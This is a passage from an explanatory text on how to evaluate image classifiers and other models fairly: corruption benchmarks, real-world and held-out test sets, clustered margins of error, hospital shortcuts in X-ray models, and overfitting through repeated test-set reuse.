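If a good score depends largely on similarity between the training alterations and the test corruptions, it should get worse on corruptions unlike any in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues programmed 30 new corruptions and selected ten that were far from the original 15. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training had about the same error on both sets, and chose the selection method before looking at how the augmentation methods performed. The table gives error rates for the same network under five kinds of training. The last column, calculated from the others, shows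 how much of each method's improvement over ordinary training remained on the new corruptions.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ten new corruptions | Improvement kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of colour and geometric changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix (blends of several altered copies) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures redrawn in other styles) | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
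| Patch Gaussian (square patches of noise) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian lost most of its gain in robustness on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian adds noise to training images, and several of ImageNet-C's corruptions are noise or act like it. Five models that didn't depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error on the new corruptions, which suggests that those corruptions weren't simply harder.

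The results in the last column depend on which ten corruptions the researchers chose. Without two of them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, hardly better than the 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix would still have had the lowest error, at 54.3%.

Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to the training set in ordinary machine learning and corruptions to the test set. On this view ImageNet-C is tiny, because its 3.75 million altered pictures cover only 15 types of corruption, and the number of types matters for a claim about unfamiliar corruptions. The researchers therefore recommend that developers tune on some types and report results on others that differ from them. ImageNet-C includes a few extra corruptions for tuning, but these are too similar to the 15 in the test to serve this purpose.

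### Models trained on the web

The developers of AutoAugment and AugMix could list every alteration they had used, but nobody can do that for a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web pictures that developers use for training, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital damage. If a model trained on such data does well on ImageNet-C, the score alone can't show whether the model copes well with damaged pictures in general or has had practice with these kinds of damage.

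However, some common corruptions still cause problems. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested recent open-weight models that answer questions about pictures. On one set of questions, making the pictures much darker lowered nine models' scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1 points. Enlarging or warping the picture lowered some models' scores by more than 30 points. Familiarity may be part of the explanation, since the web probably contains far more dark photographs than ones taken through frosted glass. Saxena and colleagues emphasise a weakness in handling spatial changes, and their results fit either explanation. Either way, we can't assume that web training has prepared a model equally for everything in ImageNet-C.

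Coping with a corruption is also different from identifying it. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested 18 such models with four-choice questions about 27 distortions. The best model got 61.9% right, about the same as the average person. That is a poor score for identifying distortions, but it doesn't measure how well the models recognise objects in distorted pictures.

### LAION-C's artificial distortions

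Li and colleagues wanted alterations that were unlikely to appear in the training data of web-trained models, even if they had to be very artificial. They made six, each at five intensities, and applied them to ImageNet validation pictures, which they had grouped into 16 broad categories and filtered by hand to remove ambiguous content. With 273 pictures in each category, this gives 16 × 273 × 6 × 5 = 131,040 test pictures.

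The study tested 58 models, most of them image classifiers, and 19 people. Each person sat in a darkened booth and saw 600 distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each, with two seconds after each picture to choose a category. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. The last column gives the accuracy of one large vision transformer before and after extra training on the six distortions.

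| Distortion | What it does | Best model | Best human | Before → after extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 45.2% → 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short coloured lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 51.2% → 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 69.8% → 96.8% |
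| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 88.2% → 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 81.0% | 40.4% | 64.4% → 89.8% |
| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other pictures | 53.4% | 35.7% | 24.6% → 67.4% |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best human results and 47.0% for all participants together. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar distortions, although people were far ahead only a few years earlier.

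The extra training was a check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to recognise the objects, but it also shows how much training on the test's own distortions can raise the score. After training on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions, the model's average accuracy on distorted pictures rose from about 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures stayed at about 99%. A developer who trained a model this way without disclosing it would appear to have beaten the best model in the study by 20 points.

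### How new are the distortions?

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. One is that the search found pictures like ImageNet-C's. A similar search for photomosaics and glitch art would also be useful, since people post both online and a public program inspired the code for the glitched distortion.

Their next reason is that LAION-C is harder for the same models, even when both tests use the same 16 categories. But they chose its distortions to be hard, after early trials in which models coped with simpler ones, and set the top intensity at a level where either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would be reduced to guessing. Difficulty can also come from missing information, since at the top intensity the stickers cover about 92% of the object and the geometric shapes about 93%. And a new distortion can be easy. The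 luminance checkerboard is presumably rare on the web too, yet one model got 98.6% of those pictures right.

The remaining reason is a distance between collections of pictures, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features and calculates

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Unlike the accuracy figures, this distance doesn't depend on how many errors the models make. But it compares whole collections. Mintun and colleagues found that a distance between averages predicted error poorly, because a few close examples can prepare a model for an alteration. Several thousand photomosaics among 400 million pictures would hardly change LAION's averages. A better check would measure how far each LAION-C picture is from its nearest neighbours in LAION.

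The evidence makes it likely that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to these models, but it doesn't establish that the distortions were absent from their training. ImageNet-C still has some value. Across 40 models, Kendall's τ between the two sets of scores was 0.66, so both tests ranked about 83% of model pairs in the same order. If LAION-C is new to the models, training on similar distortions can't fully explain good scores on ImageNet-C.

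### Whether strange distortions can stand in for unforeseen ones

Li and colleagues accept that their distortions are unnatural, and the city's roadside cameras will never produce a picture made of tiny photographs. They defend the distortions as a proxy, arguing that nobody can collect in advance the unforeseen inputs that models will meet in use, so the next best test is to use other inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. They also chose distortions that require abilities useful elsewhere. A model can recognise an object under geometric shapes only if it can cope with partial views, and the checkerboard requires it to adjust to local changes in light.

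This defence would be strongest if models had a general ability to handle surprises, because a model that did well on one strange distortion would then usually do well on others. The results are mixed. Stickers and geometric shapes both cover most of the object, but a large model called BEiT-v2 scored 43.8% on stickers, against 24.6% for the vision transformer in the table, and 11.8% on shapes, against 64.4%. Anyone using these results to predict how the two models would cope with a spider's web across the lens would have to decide whether a web is more like the stickers or the shapes.

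The small number of distortions also limits what the average can show. Li and colleagues used enough pictures to make a three-point difference between models statistically significant, but only for these six distortions. The best model averages 67.5%, with scores ranging from 48.8% to 97.2%. If the six were a random sample of strange distortions, which they aren't, the standard error of that average would be about 8 points.

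A model can also get the right answer for a reason that wouldn't help in real use. Li and colleagues think the models that succeed when stickers hide nearly all of the object rely on what is left of the background. A roadside model that reports a pedestrian whenever it detects a zebra crossing might do well on a similar test but raise false alarms at empty crossings.

Familiar corruptions can still help predict some real failures. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied nine ordinary corruptions to pictures that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed and then photographed. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the pictures it classified correctly when clean by how much confidence it kept in the right answer under corruption. The 20% of pictures with the least remaining confidence contained 67% of the failures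 on mildly altered screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. When pictures were ranked by confidence on the clean versions instead, the bottom 20% contained 58% and 36%. These figures concern which pictures a given model will fail on, so they don't show that a model with a good corruption score will cope with unfamiliar alterations.

### What a tester should disclose

A synthetic score is hard to interpret without knowing the training augmentations. The developer should list them with their intensities, including any that only resemble the test alterations. For instance, the camera supplier should mention that it lowered the contrast of its training pictures even if it never used the fog filter, because low contrast looks somewhat like fog. Mintun and colleagues suggest measuring this similarity and repeating the test with corruptions unlike the training augmentations. For a model trained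 on web data, the developer can search the data for pictures that resemble the test alterations and report what it finds. If it can't search the data, it should report that the model's exposure to such pictures is unknown.

The tester should also explain how they chose the alterations, which ones they rejected and whether any model's scores influenced the choice. Mintun and colleagues chose corruptions unlike those in an existing test, while Li and colleagues wanted ones that were both unusual and hard. Both aims are reasonable, but an average score over alterations chosen for difficulty will tend to understate how well models handle unusual inputs in general.

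Finally, the tester should state which types of alteration were secret, from whom and until when. Keeping only the pictures secret does little to keep the test unfamiliar if the developer can apply the same filter to other pictures. LAION-C's pictures and code are public, but Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it except for analysis. *Back to Source* (2026), a paper on models that adapt during testing, has already used the code to apply the distortions to other datasets. That use is legitimate, but a distortion is no longer new to a model that has adapted to it during the test. If the supplier wants to claim that its cameras cope with unfamiliar conditions, an outside tester could choose several new types of alteration after the supplier has finished the model, and report those results separately from the results for digital fog.

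## What does a large and varied real-world test set show?

Synthetic tests cover only the factors somebody thought of, but a sample of real inputs can include others. Suppose the city picks 10,000 moments at random from everything its roadside cameras recorded over a winter, people label the pictures, and an evaluator counts the model's mistakes. Fog, tilted poles and spiders' webs each appear in the sample about as often as they did that winter.

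Write z for a full description of the conditions under which a camera took a picture. The error rate over the winter is

R = Σ P(z) · R(z), summed over all conditions z,

where P(z) is how often the conditions occurred and R(z) is the error rate under them. A synthetic test measures R(z) for a few chosen conditions and leaves P(z) unknown. A random sample estimates R as a whole, even if nobody knows what the conditions were. This is why it can support a population claim.

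The claim covers only the population the city sampled, in this case those cameras in that winter. A collection can also be huge and varied without being a random sample of anything useful. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) point out in *ObjectNet* that big collections of web photographs contain what people wanted to share, so they leave out many ordinary backgrounds, angles and lighting conditions. Adding more pictures from the same source makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

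Labels are another source of error. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) tested a system that finds and identifies animals in pictures from camera traps, which are cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. Of the 904 detections counted as false alarms, 854 were at spots where the annotators had marked nothing, but many of these showed animals that the annotators had missed or that were only partly visible. The measured false-alarm rate was therefore too high.

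### Pictures, sites and the margin of error

If the model gets 90% of 10,000 independent pictures right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 0.6 points.

But real pictures usually come in clusters. Suppose the 10,000 come from 20 crossings, with 500 from each. Pictures from one crossing share a background, a camera and many of the same pedestrians, so the model tends to get them right or wrong together. The within-site correlation ρ measures how strong this tendency is. At 90% accuracy, even a ρ of 0.05 means that accuracy varies between crossings with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 6.7 percentage points.

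With m pictures per site, the result for each picture is correlated with the results for m − 1 others. This multiplies the variance of the average by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 499 × 0.05 ≈ 26.

Dividing 10,000 by the design effect gives an effective sample of about 385 independent pictures, so the margin of error is about 3 points. The table compares this with other ways of collecting the data, assuming 90% accuracy throughout and a ρ of 0.05 where the data come from sites.

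| Pictures | Sites | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | (all independent) | 1 | 10,000 | 0.6 points |
| 10,000 | 20 | 26 | 385 | 3.0 points |
| 20,000 | 20 | 51 | 393 | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 200 | 3.5 | 2,900 | 1.1 points |

Doubling the number of pictures per crossing hardly helps, because the effective sample can't exceed the number of crossings divided by ρ, a limit of 400 here. Spreading the same 10,000 pictures over ten times as many crossings cuts the margin by almost two thirds. The 3-point margin is itself slightly too small because there are only 20 crossings, and the usual correction for so few raises it to about 3.2 points.

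This calculation treats the 20 crossings as a sample from a larger set. If the city has only those 20, the average already covers every crossing, so the differences between them add no uncertainty and the margin goes back to about 0.6 points. The same data therefore give a much more precise estimate for these 20 crossings than for crossings in general.

Evaluators rarely know ρ beforehand, but they can use a cluster bootstrap instead of the formula. The bootstrap repeatedly draws whole sites at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the accuracy each time. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* resampled camera sites this way and reported 90.1% accuracy on data from outside the training sources, with a 95% interval from 89.4% to 90.8%.

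The same problem arises when a language model answers each test question several times, because its answers to one question are not independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites earlier work showing that standard errors that account for this can be more than three times as large as the ones people usually report.

### When the test contains no failures

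Suppose the model finds every pedestrian in plain view in all n independent test pictures. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the statisticians' rule of three, if a system passes all n randomly drawn test cases, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A system with a perfect score on 10,000 pictures could therefore still fail on about one picture in 3,300. A single failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n. For the same reason, it is very expensive to show by driving alone that a self-driving car rarely causes a death.

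Clustering matters even more here. Perhaps the model fails wherever a shop window reflects the street. Whether this happens depends on the crossing, so the relevant n is the number of crossings, which is 20. If the model had no such failure at 20 randomly chosen crossings, up to 14% of the city's crossings could still have the problem. (The exact formula gives 14%, because 3/n is slightly too high when n is small.)

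### Test data from new places, times and users

To find out how the model will do on a camera the city installs next month, the evaluator has to keep whole cameras out of training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets on this principle. One of them, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, and none of the test photographs come from cameras used in training. The lighting, vegetation and angle are therefore new to the model, as they would be in a new installation.

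The table gives results for standard networks of the time on six of the datasets. For iWildCam, the F1 score combines the share of a species' animals that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species. The score is averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Task | New in the test | Measure | Comparison score | Test score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
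| Name the animal (iWildCam) | Cameras | F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find tumour tissue (Camelyon17) | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Complete computer code | Code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Find heads of wheat | Countries | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classify land use from satellites | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Predict a review's star rating | Users | Accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 71.9% (average user) | 53.8% |

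A model may score lower on new data because that data is harder, not because it is new. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and densely packed heads are difficult for any model to tell apart. To account for this in the wheat and satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the test countries or years, and scored both models on data from those countries or years. The second model's score, shown in the table as the comparison score, was much higher, so difficulty alone can't explain most of the gap.

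For the animals and the code, the comparison score comes from new examples from the same cameras or repositories as the training data. This comparison is reasonable because the test cameras and repositories were chosen at random from many, so they should not be much harder or easier than the training ones. It is weaker for the tumours because the test data come from one hospital, and harder slides there could explain some of the 23-point gap.

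The tumour data also show that a test set with many pictures can still be a small sample. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the same kind of network on pictures from three of the five hospitals. The network got 96.6% right on new pictures from those three, 78.7% at the fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth. The last two figures are based on 34,904 and 85,054 pictures, so their margins of error would be below half a point if the pictures were independent. But all 455,954 pictures in the dataset are small patches cut from just 50 slides, and a claim about hospitals in general would rest on only two hospitals not used in training, whose results differ by 11 points.

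The ten datasets aren't a fair sample of real-world changes either. Koh and colleagues chose them partly because standard models did much worse on the new data, and left out other datasets where the drop was small, including one on recognising objects from cars in new locations. The table therefore shows that large drops happen, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Newer models do better on some of these tests. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP, a model already trained on a large collection of captioned pictures. On iWildCam, their method reached an F1 score of 49.6 for familiar cameras and 38.1 for new ones, a gap of 11.5 points instead of 16. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model gave 47.2 and 35.6, a gap of 11.6 points, so the improvement since 2020 probably comes mostly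 from starting with CLIP. They used a fairly small version of CLIP, so the result doesn't show how large the gap would be for the best current models.

### Photographs taken to order

Evaluators can also get varied images by giving photographers specific instructions. To make ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects at home. Software randomly chose the room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, then showed an animated outline of the pose on the person's phone. The 5,982 participants took 95,824 pictures. The team kept 50,000 of them, covering 313 kinds of object, and recorded the requested room, angle and rotation for each.

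Six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40–45 points lower on ObjectNet than on the same kinds of object in ImageNet. ResNet-152, for instance, got 29% right on ObjectNet. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) did much better. It learned from 5.4 billion captioned pictures and then from 22 million videos, and it scored 88.2% on the 113 kinds of object that the two collections share and 79.0% on all 313 in ObjectNet. It scored 85.4% on ImageNet, but that score covers 1,000 kinds of object, so we can't conclude that ObjectNet has become the easier test.

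ObjectNet combines features of a real sample and a designed experiment. Assigning objects to rooms at random should prevent chairs from appearing mostly in living rooms, which helps to separate the effect of the object from that of the room. But it also makes unusual scenes, such as a chair on its side in a bathroom, more common than they are in ordinary homes, so a model's accuracy on ObjectNet doesn't estimate its accuracy there.

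Barbu and colleagues couldn't control everything. They discarded about 48% of the pictures, some objects are hard to balance in the requested pose, and people hold some objects more often than others. Object and pose therefore remain somewhat correlated, as do object and colour.

They also report gaps of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles, and attribute much of the drop to these factors. However, they ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object before averaging, which produces a gap even when the conditions make no difference. Each kind of object has about 160 pictures, or about 40 per room. For an object that the model recognises 29% of the time, chance alone would produce a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst of four equally difficult rooms. Chance produces a smaller gap for objects that the model almost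 always or almost never recognises, so it probably doesn't explain the whole reported gap. Comparing all the kitchen pictures with all the bathroom pictures would be a better test, because it involves no ranking.

### Why real data seldom identify causes

The city's own pictures have no random assignment at all. Suppose that 90% of its foggy pictures come from tilted cameras, because fog gathers at a riverside crossing where the poles lean, but only 10% of its clear pictures do. With the error rates from the earlier example (4% in clear air and 10% in fog for level cameras, 6% and 30% for tilted ones), the evaluator finds:

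error in foggy pictures = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 28%,

error in clear pictures = 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2%.

Fog appears to add 23.8 points, compared with 15 in the balanced experiment, and a larger sample wouldn't change that.

The 23.8 figure correctly describes the pictures the city receives, and it would help someone predict how many more mistakes to expect on a foggy day, as long as the poles stay as they are. It is misleading for someone deciding what to fix, because straightening every pole would cut the error rate in fog from 28% to 10%, and fog would then add only 6 points.

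### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this problem in practice in a medical study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 when tested on other patients from the same two places. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

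At Indiana, which supplied no training data, the AUC was 0.815. More surprisingly, the model did better on the Mount Sinai and NIH test X-rays together than on the Mount Sinai ones alone (0.805) or the NIH ones alone (0.733).

The reason is that pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays were positive, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Someone who ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would already do well. Working back from the published results, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other X-rays did. Counting ties as half, this gives

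AUC = (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86,

which agrees with the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues report for ranking by hospital alone.

The hospital is also easy to recognise from the X-ray. A separate network trained for this purpose correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH X-rays and more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, but most parts of the image were enough by themselves. The pneumonia model could therefore have used this information, though the result doesn't show that it did.

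To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each system varied. They trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC at Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
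| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital gave no information about the diagnosis, the networks did about equally well on X-rays from the training hospitals and from Indiana. As the hospital became more informative, their scores rose at the training hospitals but did not improve in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% intervals there overlap, running from 0.552 to 0.730 for the most extreme Mount Sinai group and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one.

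### Labels, subgroups and matching

The simplest remedy is to record more about each test picture. If the city notes the weather, the camera and its angle, the evaluator can separate level from tilted cameras and recover the 6-point and 24-point effects of fog. But someone has to know what to record. Zech and colleagues found that a network could perfectly distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on the wards. They noticed only after looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different makers and that one set was stored with its colours inverted.

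When test examples are labeled by subgroup, the evaluator can report results for each subgroup as well as the average. *WILDS* includes a classifier for toxic online comments that is 92.2% accurate on average. Its accuracy drops to 56.0% on the worst subgroup, where each subgroup contains either the toxic or the harmless comments that mention a particular demographic group. In the camera-trap study, by contrast, accuracy stayed between 89.4% and 91.3% in desert, savanna and woodland. That makes it less likely that the model depends on one habitat's scenery, although the test would not reveal a shortcut that works in all three habitats.

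Small subgroups can look bad by chance. In the review task, the model's accuracy averages 71.9% but is only 53.8% for the user at the 10th percentile. If every user had 50 reviews and the model were equally good for all of them, the 10th percentile would still be about 64%. An evaluator who reports the worst of many subgroups should therefore give the margin of error for that subgroup's accuracy, and preferably check the finding on new data.

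Matching is closer to an experiment. The evaluator pairs each foggy picture with a clear one from the same camera at the same time of day. As with synthetic pairs, whatever stays the same within a pair cancels out, including the tilt of the pole, even if nobody recorded it. But matching can't separate the effect of fog from changes that come with it, as drivers may use their headlights and pedestrians may wear thicker coats. The result also applies only to cameras that have both foggy and clear pictures. In this city most of those would be the tilted ones by the river, so the average over pairs would be close to their 24-point loss.

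All of these methods need enough pictures of each combination. If 5% of the city's 10,000 pictures are foggy and a tenth of those come from level cameras, only 50 pictures show fog from a level camera. The estimated effect of fog on level cameras would be 6 points with a margin of about 8, so the estimate could easily come out as zero. Getting the margin below 3 points would take a random sample of about 100,000 pictures, and more if the foggy ones came from a few nights at the same pole.

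Each extra factor splits the pictures into smaller groups. With ten yes-or-no labels, 10,000 pictures would average only about ten per combination, and some combinations would have fewer because the pictures aren't evenly spread. Three independent conditions that each occur in 1% of pictures occur together in one picture in a million. The city could collect more pictures on foggy days, but it would then have to reweight them before estimating its overall error rate. If it has no pictures of fog with a level camera, it has to wait for some, send someone out to take them, or make them synthetically.

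## How does a held-out test set stop being held out?

The city's 10,000 labelled pictures give a fair estimate of the model's error rate only if nothing about the model depends on them. The supplier can break that independence without meaning to cheat. It may use scores on the pictures to choose between models. The pictures may end up in a web collection that the model was trained on. Or the training data may contain pictures very similar to the test pictures, such as another frame of the same pedestrian.

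### Choosing models by their test scores

Suppose the supplier trains 1,000 models, tests them all on the city's pictures and keeps the one with the best score. Even if every model has a true accuracy of 90%, the scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The best of 1,000 independent scores would be about 3.2 standard errors above the average, so the supplier would report about 91%.

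Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound on this kind of error. For one model and n independent test examples, the chance that the score is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). For k models that the developer fixed before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this chance to δ and solving for ε gives

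ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 and 3.0 for a million. The bound grows slowly with the number of models, k, because k is inside a logarithm.

But developers usually look at a score, change the model and test it again, so the final model depends on all the earlier scores. Even if each test gave only a yes or a no, k tests could produce 2ᵏ different series of answers, each leading to a different model. The bound must then cover 2ᵏ models instead of k, so it grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n). For 1,000 tests on 10,000 pictures, it rises to 19 points.

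Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that achieves an error of this order. For a yes-or-no task, the attacker submits k lists of random answers and keeps the lists that score at least 50%. The final submission is the majority vote of these lists on each picture. Each kept list agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a normal approximation, 1,000 lists would give a score of about 57% on 10,000 pictures, and 10,000 lists would give about 71%. The attacker never looked at a picture, so the true accuracy is still 50%.

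### Revealing less about the test data

One defence is to give developers less information about the held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduces an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets developers reuse a held-out set. When a developer asks for a result, the algorithm calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two results are close, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and counts this towards a limit. Once it reaches the limit, it stops answering. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the held-out set's size.

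Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions. It reports a new score only if that score beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A competitor can make only a limited number of such improvements, which greatly reduces the number of possible series of reported scores. For k submissions and n test pictures, the error in the reported best score is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^⅓, however the competitor chooses the submissions. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 pictures, that is about 12 percentage points, before any constant factor. The bound is too loose to serve as a margin of error, and is useful mainly because it hardly worsens as submissions accumulate.

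The Ladder also hides small but real improvements, and competitors can weaken it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set size needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the ranking hardly changed. That competition already had little overfitting, so the result shows that the method did little harm there but doesn't show that it was needed.

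### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

The attack requires someone to exploit the scores deliberately. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) used a new ImageNet test set to check whether ordinary research does similar damage by accident. Researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet validation pictures for almost a decade.

To build ImageNetV2, researchers collected new pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original ImageNet, and took only those uploaded in a similar period. Paid workers then saw grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a named object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The workers also judged some of the original pictures. For each of the 1,000 kinds of object, the researchers drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies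 matched those of the originals, for a total of 10,000 pictures.

Accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 11 to 14 points lower, far more than chance could explain. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. However, the models' ranking hardly changed, and their scores closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Recht and colleagues argue that reuse of the old test is an unlikely explanation. If it were the cause, later models' improvements should have shrunk on the new pictures, because those models had more opportunity to adapt to the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one. This is good evidence that progress on ImageNet was real, but, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

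They suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they instead used only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 70%, average accuracy was just 3 points below the original. With the most frequently selected pictures, it was 2 points above.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching. With only about ten workers per picture, the measured selection frequency is noisy. Most of the unfiltered Flickr pictures are harder to recognise than ImageNet's, so when seven workers out of ten select a picture, that result is more likely to overstate the true frequency if the picture came from Flickr than if it came from ImageNet. Matching on the measured frequency therefore lets in Flickr pictures that are harder than their ImageNet counterparts.

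Engstrom and colleagues checked this by showing each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the first measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. Those 3.6 points could come from reuse of the original test set or from some other difference between the datasets. ImageNetV2 is still useful for comparing models, including measuring effective robustness, but the drop in accuracy on it shouldn't be read as the amount of overfitting.

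### Evidence from Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison. It usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part during the competition and on the private part only at the end. Both parts come from the same source, so a large gap between the scores suggests that competitors have adapted to the public part.

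Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private test scores in 120 competitions for *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little overfitting. The most popular competition scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. If the models had been fixed in advance, the bound on the error would be 0.5 points. For models chosen using earlier scores, the worst-case bound scales as √(k/n) for k submissions and n examples, which is about 38 points here. The public and private scores agreed closely, even among the top 10% of submissions. In another competition, the best submissions scored about one point worse on the private part.

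Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger average gaps, but each had another problem. One didn't properly randomize its data split, and another had data from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part with at most 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples, though the seven-person case shows that the number of independent sources matters too.

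Blum and Hardt suggest that the results may be good because researchers who keep only clear improvements are more or less following the Ladder without knowing it. But Kaggle also hides the answers and limits how often people can submit. Its record is therefore reassuring about repeated scoring under those rules, but we can infer little from it about a public test whose answers a developer can train on.

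### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is a particular concern for language models, because they learn from so much web text. Researchers have studied it with GSM8K, a public test of school arithmetic problems. Two groups made replacements for it, which differ in how much they change:

| | GSM1k | GSM-Symbolic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is new | The whole problem | Names and numbers |
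| What stays similar | Style and difficulty | Wording and method of solution |
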